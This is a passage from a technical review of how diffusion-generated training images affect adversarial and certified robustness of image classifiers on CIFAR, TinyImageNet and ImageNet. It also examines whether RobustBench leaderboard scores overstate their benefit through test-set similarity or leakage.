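| 90% | 94.40% | 73.77% |
| 100% | 94.41% | 73.56% |

Replacing a tenth of each batch with generated images raised clean accuracy by almost 12 points and robust accuracy by almost six. The best share of generated images was 90%, compared with the 80% that Wang and colleagues used for Wide ResNets.

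The total gain of 17 points in robust accuracy does not show that transformers benefit more than convolutional networks. Wu and colleagues always tested the final checkpoint, so their model without generated images probably suffered from robust overfitting, which would inflate the gain. Wang and colleagues' WRN-28-10, a convolutional network, gained 19 points when measured at the final checkpoint but only ten at the best one.

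Clean accuracy is better evidence that transformers need more data. Without generated images, the transformer reached only 77.16%, while Wide ResNets typically reach about 85%. Robust overfitting probably doesn't explain this gap, because it usually leaves clean accuracy unharmed.

With enough generated images, the transformer was also more efficient. After 2,000 epochs, ViT-B/2 reached 71.31% accuracy under AutoAttack, compared with 70.69% for a WRN-70-16 that had three times as many parameters and needed almost twice as much computation per image. Training for 6,000 epochs raised the transformer's accuracy to 72.52%.

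Part of the difference could have come from the optimizer, the rule that turns gradients into weight updates. Wu and colleagues trained the transformer with Lion, while the Wide ResNets had been trained with stochastic gradient descent. When they trained a WRN-28-10 with Lion as well, its robust accuracy hardly changed, from 67.31% to 67.42%. The transformer depended on Lion much more, and with stochastic gradient descent even its clean accuracy was only 75.06%.

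The advantage in robust accuracy was smaller on CIFAR-100. ViT-B/2 reached 42.74%, practically the same as WRN-70-16's 42.67%. The larger ViT-L/2 reached 44.07%, but it trained for three times as many epochs. Its clean accuracy was 82.45%, more than seven points above WRN-70-16's.

### Provable guarantees

Certified accuracy counts only the test images that a classifier labels correctly and for which a proof rules out any successful attack within the budget. It can therefore be lower than the true robust accuracy but never higher. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) points out that the proof shows only that a prediction is stable. A provably stable prediction can still be wrong, so certified accuracy also requires the correct label.

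One way to obtain the proof is to limit how fast the network's outputs can change. Suppose that changing the input by a distance r never moves the list of class scores by more than Lr. The difference between two scores then changes by at most √2·Lr. If the highest score leads the next one by a margin m, the prediction cannot change within a distance of

$$r=\frac{m}{\sqrt2\,L}$$

Designers usually build every layer so that L is at most 1 for the whole network. At the common ℓ2 budget of 36/255, a correct prediction is then certified if its margin is at least 0.2. Checking this takes only one pass through the network, but constraining L makes it harder to fit the training data.

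In *Raising the Bar for Certified Adversarial Robustness with Diffusion Models*, Altstidl, Dobre and colleagues (2023) added one, five or ten million EDM images to the training of four such networks. Generated images made up 70% of each batch. The table shows the best certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 across the settings they tried.

| Network | Budget | Certified, original images | Certified, with generated images |
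|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞-dist Net | ℓ∞, 8/255 | 34.25% | 37.53% |
| SortNet with dropout | ℓ∞, 8/255 | 39.72% | 41.32% |
| SortNet without dropout | ℓ∞, 8/255 | 37.44% | 41.78% |
| LOT | ℓ2, 36/255 | 64.53% | 69.05% |
| GloroNet | ℓ2, 36/255 | 65.21% | 68.12% |

The largest gain from generated images at equal training length was 5.28 points, for SortNet without dropout. This slightly overstates the benefit, because removing dropout had weakened the network trained on original images. The best SortNet with generated images was only 2.1 points better than the best one without them.

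SortNet still gives the clearest evidence about when extra images help. Altstidl and colleagues measured the generalization gap as clean accuracy on training images minus clean accuracy on test images. With dropout, the gap was 4.2 points before generated images were added, and adding them raised certified accuracy by 1.6 points. Without dropout, the gap was 12.9 points, and adding them raised certified accuracy by 4.3 points. Generated images reduced overfitting, as dropout does, but without restricting the network, so the network without dropout ended up with slightly higher certified accuracy.

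In these experiments, versions of a network with a larger gap gained more, and the slope of this relationship was similar for all four networks. But the starting level differed between networks, so the gap alone does not predict how much a new type of network will gain.

Robust overfitting cannot explain these gains, because certified accuracy fell by less than half a percentage point between the best and final epochs even without generated images. The two networks that Altstidl and colleagues examined more closely improved in different ways. LOT classified more test images correctly with about the same safety margins, while SortNet mostly gained larger margins.

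Newer networks have gained more. *Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2025) introduced BRONet, and *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) introduced a network without convolutions that scales to two billion parameters. The table gives certified accuracy at an ℓ2 budget of 36/255.

| Network | Dataset | Original images | With generated images |
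|---|---|---|---|
| BRONet | CIFAR-10 | 70.6% | 78.3% |
| BRONet | CIFAR-100 | 40.2% | 49.1% |
| BRONet | ImageNet | 37.6% | 40.7% |
| LipNeXt, 256 million parameters | CIFAR-10 | 73.2% | 79.2% |
| LipNeXt, 256 million parameters | CIFAR-100 | 44.1% | 51.2% |

Hu and colleagues found that enlarging LipNeXt further when training on the original CIFAR images raised clean accuracy but lowered certified accuracy. A 512-million-parameter version trained with generated images reached 81.7% on CIFAR-10. Generated images therefore made the larger network useful, much as they do in adversarial training.

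On ImageNet, BRONet gained only three points from generated images, but Lai and colleagues added just two million, fewer than two for each real image. The two-billion-parameter LipNeXt reached 41.2% without any generated images, slightly more than BRONet reached with them. It is still unclear whether generated images would improve LipNeXt's ImageNet result.

These certified scores are not comparable to the robust accuracies on RobustBench, which uses an ℓ2 budget three and a half times as large for CIFAR-10. At an ℓ2 budget of 1, the largest LipNeXt had a certified accuracy of only 22.4% on ImageNet.

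### Real images on the scale of the web

*The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* compares 36 vision models whose training sets range from 1.2 million to 22 billion images, but none of them had adversarial training. Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues tested existing models on altered pictures, so their study doesn't show whether billions of images would help adversarial training more than a few million do.

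The alterations ranged from colour changes and overlaid geometric patterns to artistic versions of the same objects. They had no size limit and did not use the model's gradients. The attack success rate is the share of pictures a model classifies correctly before the alteration that it gets wrong afterwards.

Larger models usually have larger training sets, so the two effects are hard to separate. When Zimmerli and colleagues fitted both factors together, the drop in success rate per tenfold increase in data shrank from 3.2 points to 0.5, while the drop per tenfold increase in parameters stayed large, at 12.5 points.

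They argue that careful selection of images matters more than volume. DINOv2-G trained on 142 million selected images and had the lowest attack success rate, 10.3%. The best SigLIP models trained on about 155 times as many images and did nearly as well. Several CLIP models, trained on hundreds of millions or billions of loosely filtered web images, did worse than the overall trend predicted.

This is suggestive at best, because DINOv2 also differs from the others in its training method. Among CLIP models of the same design, those trained on more data were almost always harder to fool. The DINOv2 result does agree with Carmon and colleagues' finding that random web pictures barely improve adversarial training on CIFAR-10, while relevant ones help a lot.

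The study trained networks against attacks only in a separate experiment with three ResNet-50 networks. Zimmerli and colleagues overlaid geometric patterns on half of the training images and trained each network for three more epochs. The networks could then handle new shapes and rotations of the patterns, but not new colours. The patterns were fixed designs rather than the worst perturbations a search could find, so even this experiment is quite different from PGD training.

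The study therefore leaves to future work the question of how much web-scale data would help against gradient-based attacks. Ordinary training on more images is unlikely to be enough, since robust accuracy stayed at zero when Carmon and colleagues tried it on CIFAR-10.

However, adversarial training on web-scale data is feasible. *Double Visual Defense* (2025) describes a CLIP model trained this way on DataComp-1B, a dataset of about 1.4 billion captioned images. To reduce computation, training starts with small images and two-step PGD attacks, then moves to larger images and attacks of three and four steps. Other large models adversarially trained on this dataset have set ImageNet records far above earlier ones, but they were also larger than the earlier models, so it is unclear how much the data contributed.

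### Does the original gap predict the gain?

Altstidl and colleagues' finding may explain the differences between these settings. Additional images should help most when a network does much better on its training images than on new ones, and least when the training set already covers the task well. This fits the CIFAR results, where adversarially trained Wide ResNets can have a robust generalization gap of about 50 points, and generated images add about ten points even to the best checkpoint.

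The ImageNet results, with gains of only three to five points, fit less clearly. ImageNet has 25 times as many training images as CIFAR-10, and the networks trained by Huang and colleagues had also been trained on other photographs, so a smaller gap between robust accuracy on training and test images would be plausible. But their generated set was small relative to the real one, which alone could explain the modest gains. A better test would keep the network fixed, increase the generated set to tens of millions of images, and measure robust accuracy on both training and test images.

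## Do leaderboard scores overstate what generated images achieve?

Models trained with generated images lead RobustBench by a wide margin. Pan, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking RobustBench*, argued that part of this lead may be an artifact, because generated training sets contain images very similar to the benchmark's test images. A generator that has never seen the test set can still produce images like those in it, so the similarity is not evidence of a leak. The leaderboard does exaggerate the effect of generated images by listing networks with very different sizes and training lengths side by side.

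### The leaderboard in 2026

In April 2026, the top ten entries in RobustBench's CIFAR-10 table for ℓ∞ attacks all relied on networks trained with 20 million to 300 million generated images. Six were single networks, two added MeanSparse to such a network, and two combined one with a ResNet-152 to reach a clean accuracy above 95%. The best model trained with photographs ranked eleventh. In the 2021 table that Croce and colleagues published, such models held the first two places.

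The CIFAR-100 leaderboard on RobustBench looks similar, and each of its top six entries used 50 million generated images in training. The table below shows the highest robust accuracy for each kind of training data.

| Training images | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Original and generated | 73.71% | 42.66% |
| Original and external photographs | 66.56% | 36.88% |
| Original only | 58.09% | 32.52% |

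On CIFAR-10, the 15.6-point gap between the first and last rows is larger than the effect of the images alone. The leading model is a WRN-94-16, while the best trained on the original images is a smaller WRN-34-20. When Wang and colleagues kept the network and training length fixed, 50 million generated images added about ten points. Larger networks and longer training probably explain much of the rest, although longer training did not help without generated images.

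The seven-point lead of models trained with generated images over those trained with photographs doesn't show that generated images are better. The best model in the second group dates from 2021 and used 500,000 photographs, and nobody has found 300 million suitable photographs to match the number of generated images. In 2021 experiments by Rebuffi and colleagues, adding 500,000 photographs produced a larger gain in robust accuracy than adding a million DDPM images.

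### Scores that fell under stronger attacks

Scores can also be too high because AutoAttack missed some adversarial examples, so RobustBench ranks models by their best known robust accuracy, which is the lowest accuracy measured under any reported attack.

For networks that only had adversarial training, the correction is usually tiny. MALT, an attack from 2024, lowered the score of the leading CIFAR-100 model from 42.67% to 42.66%. Among the top 20 entries in each table, the large corrections are for those that add a component to a network after someone else has trained it:

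| Original network | Its robust accuracy | Added component | AutoAttack | Best known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, WRN-94-16 | 73.71% | MeanSparse | 75.28% | 73.10% |
| CIFAR-10, RaWRN-70-16 | 71.07% | MeanSparse | 72.08% | 68.94% |
| CIFAR-10, WRN-70-16 | 66.56% | Neural ODE | 71.28% | 64.20% |
| CIFAR-100, WRN-70-16 | 42.66% | MeanSparse | 44.78% | 42.25% |

In all four cases, the added component seemed to improve robustness under AutoAttack, but a stronger attack lowered the score below the original network's. The network in the third row was trained with photographs and the other three with generated images, so the overestimates probably come from the added components rather than the training data. The benchmark also sometimes understates robustness, because it counts attacked images that no longer show their labeled class.

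### Do generated images count as extra data?

RobustBench's maintainers do not count generated images as extra data, so they give the number of such images in a footnote instead of marking the entry as using extra data. The marks also seem inconsistent, since both MeanSparse entries in the CIFAR-10 table appear to have one, although the networks they modify do not.

The leaderboard's mark for external data used to separate two clearly different groups. In the leaderboard summary in *Improving Robustness using Generated Data*, the five best models with external data had 59.64% to 65.87% robust accuracy, and the five best without it had 53.74% to 57.14%. By 2026, the highest-ranked single networks were all unmarked. The unmarked entries now include models trained on 50,000 images and models trained on hundreds of millions, so filtering out the marked ones no longer compares training methods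 on equal data.

The rule is defensible. On CIFAR-10, the generator is trained on the same 50,000 images as the classifier, so it uses no outside photographs. Wang and colleagues call the use of diffusion images a learning-based form of data augmentation, which would put it in the same category as CutMix.

The leaderboard's maintainers mark entries that use extra data because it gives a clear advantage, and generated images give one too. The generator is also a large trained model, and the leaderboard does not record the effort and compute used to design and train it.

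The rule is harder to defend when the generator was trained on outside images. For TinyImageNet, whose images are a subset of ImageNet, Wang and colleagues trained two WRN-28-10 classifiers, each with a million generated images. The images for one came from an EDM model trained only on TinyImageNet, and those for the other came from an EDM model trained on all of ImageNet. The DDPM result in the table comes from earlier work.

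| Generator | Generator's training images | Clean | Robust |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 51.56% | 21.56% |
| EDM | TinyImageNet | 53.62% | 23.40% |
| DDPM | ImageNet | 60.95% | 26.66% |
| EDM | ImageNet | 65.19% | 31.30% |

The generator limited to TinyImageNet added 1.8 points of robust accuracy, while the one trained on ImageNet added 9.7. The two runs had the same length and batch size. They used different shares of original images (40% and 20%), but that is unlikely to explain such a large difference. Most of the 9.7-point gain therefore came from photographs outside the benchmark's training set, even though the classifier never trained on them directly. If the generator's training set also included some of TinyImageNet's test images, that leakage would inflate the score too.

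Wang and colleagues state that they used external data only for TinyImageNet, and RobustBench has no TinyImageNet table, so this case does not affect its rankings. But it shows that the number of generated images is not enough information. A better rule would be based on which photographs any part of the training process has learned from. The maintainers already do this for classifiers, marking a 2019 model pretrained on other images as using extra data.

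### The criticism by Pan and colleagues

Pan and colleagues compared generated images with test images by feature-level similarity, which depends on a neural network's internal responses to the images instead of their pixels. They reported three findings:

- Generated training sets are significantly more similar to the test set than the original training images are.
- The test images that benefit most from generated data are those with the highest similarity scores.
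- Training on a small fraction of the generated images, such as the 1% most similar to the test images, can give about as much robustness as training on all of them.

Pan and colleagues argue that a generator that draws enough random images will produce some that closely resemble test images, so a classifier trained on a large generated dataset effectively trains on near-duplicates of the test set. They call this an "Implicit Information Advantage" and conclude that current benchmarks may overestimate how well robustness carries over to new images.

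The first finding is what we should expect from a larger dataset. If images vary in k independent ways, the distance from a test image to the nearest of N random images shrinks roughly in proportion to N^(−1/k). With k = 20, going from 50,000 images to 50 million reduces this distance by about 29%. Fifty million new photographs of the same kind would have the same effect, which would not be considered an artifact. Generated images would be more suspicious if they were closer to the test set than to other new images of the same kind. The 2021 nearest-neighbour analysis shows no sign of this for DDPM images, which were at least as close to the training set as to the test set.

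Two images can also have a high similarity score without being near-duplicates. *Not All Similarity Is Leakage* (2026), a study of synthetic faces, found that the classifiers used to judge similarity make mistakes when faces are distorted, partly hidden or at extreme angles. It recommends combining several classifiers, and reports that direct similarity scores with manual filtering remain among the most reliable ways to find individual leaks.

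Ordinary learning could explain the second finding as well as leakage could, since a classifier usually does better on test images that resemble its training images. It may also become robust more easily on typical pictures, such as a plain side view of a car, which has many close matches in any large collection, than on unusual views. To separate these explanations, we would need to know whether the same pattern appears with new photographs.

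The third finding depends on choosing the 1% by looking at the test images, so the chosen set contains information about the test set that the full set does not. A high score after this selection shows that test information can replace a lot of training data, but it doesn't show that the full set contained any test information.

A random 1% of the 50 million generated images might also do well. Wang and colleagues used 500,000 generated images, chosen without looking at the test set, and came within two points of their 400-epoch result for 50 million. Selection by similarity may also favour realistic images, which Sehwag and colleagues found more useful for training.

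### Can information about the test set get in?

Suppose that the test images are a random sample from some source, and that nothing in the training of a classifier h, including the generator, depended on them. Then, on average over possible test sets,

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\text{robust accuracy of } h \text{ on the test set}\big]=\text{robust accuracy of } h \text{ on new images from the same source}$$

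This holds no matter how closely some generated images resemble test images. If 5% of test images have a near-duplicate in the generated set, about 5% of new images will have one too. The share could be higher in the test set by chance, but that is part of ordinary sampling error. For a score of 73.71% on 10,000 images, the standard error is about 0.44 points.

The argument fails if the training and test sets share images. *Data Leakage in Visual Datasets* (2025) found such overlap in every dataset it examined. Identical images usually made up less than 3%, and near-identical ones as much as 7%. If 7% of CIFAR-10's test images had a near-identical copy in the training set and the 73.71% model classified all of these correctly under attack, its robust accuracy on the others would be 71.7%, so the score would be two points too high. Models trained only on the original images would benefit from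 the same copies, so the overlap could explain little of the lead from generated images.

Diffusion models can also copy their training images. *PRIVET* (2025) describes a diffusion model trained on only 1,000 CIFAR-10 images. Most of its 1,000 samples were blurry or showed only the background colour and overall shape, but some were copies of training images. The copies were detectable because the smallest distances from samples to training images were much shorter than those from samples to test images. Models trained on all 50,000 images should copy less. Copying would make generated images less useful, because the classifier already has the originals. It could reproduce a test image only if the training set contained a duplicate or near-duplicate of that image.

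Researchers' own choices are a more plausible cause of overstated scores. For years, they have compared generators, training settings and checkpoints on the same 10,000 test images. Keeping whatever scores best gradually fits the methods to those images, which can inflate any score on the leaderboard, whether or not the method uses generated images.

### Evidence from new test images

Recht and colleagues built CIFAR-10.1 as a new test set for CIFAR-10. Its images differ slightly in distribution from the originals, so most models score lower on it. But for many earlier models, plotting accuracy on CIFAR-10.1 against accuracy on CIFAR-10 gives a straight line. A model that had fitted the original test images should fall below this line.

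*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019) used CIFAR-10.1 to check two classifiers trained on adversarial images with deliberately wrong labels. The classifiers reached 44% and 55% clean accuracy, higher than would be expected from their accuracy on the original CIFAR-10 test set, so their ability to classify ordinary images was not limited to that test set.

Croce and colleagues made the closest comparison for adversarially trained models. They ran AutoAttack on CIFAR-10.1, CINIC-10 (whose images come from a different source) and CIFAR-10-C (which adds distortions such as fog). Robust accuracy on each correlated strongly with robust accuracy on CIFAR-10. Eight of the 39 models trained for ℓ∞ robustness had used DDPM images.

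This is reassuring but not decisive, because the correlation can be strong even if the scores of one group are moderately biased. For example, if the scores have a standard deviation of six points and the eight DDPM models all lie three points below an otherwise perfect line but are otherwise typical, the correlation is still about 0.98. The comparison also predates EDM and the training sets of 20 million images or more that now lead the table.

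Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *OODRobustBench*, tested a much wider range of conditions, with 23 changes in the kind of image and six in the kind of attack. They argued that 39 models with similar architectures and three test sets were too few to establish a reliable trend. With 706 models, they found an almost perfect linear relationship between robustness on the standard test sets and on many of the altered ones, but robustness fell severely when the images changed. High leaderboard scores therefore overstate how robust a model will be on unfamiliar kinds of images, though this problem is not specific to generated training data.

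The most direct test of the criticism would use CIFAR-10.1 to compare models trained with and without EDM images. If near-duplicates inflate scores, the models trained with generated images should lose more robust accuracy than the trend predicts. CIFAR-10.1 has only about 2,000 images, so each score is uncertain by about a percentage point, and the test would need several models of each kind.

Another test could show what the most similar 1% contributes. Researchers could choose the generated images closest to one half of the CIFAR-10 test set, train on them, and measure robust accuracy on both halves. A high score only on the half used for selection would mean the result came from test information, while similar scores on both halves would mean the selected images are good training data.

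Researchers could also remove the generated images closest to the test set and train again. If robust accuracy hardly changed, near-duplicates could not explain the gain. A large fall would be harder to interpret, because the removal would leave gaps in the training data around the test images, making the test set harder than a new one. Uesato and colleagues' results with photographs suggest that the fall would be small, since removing near-copies of test images lowered accuracy by at most two points.
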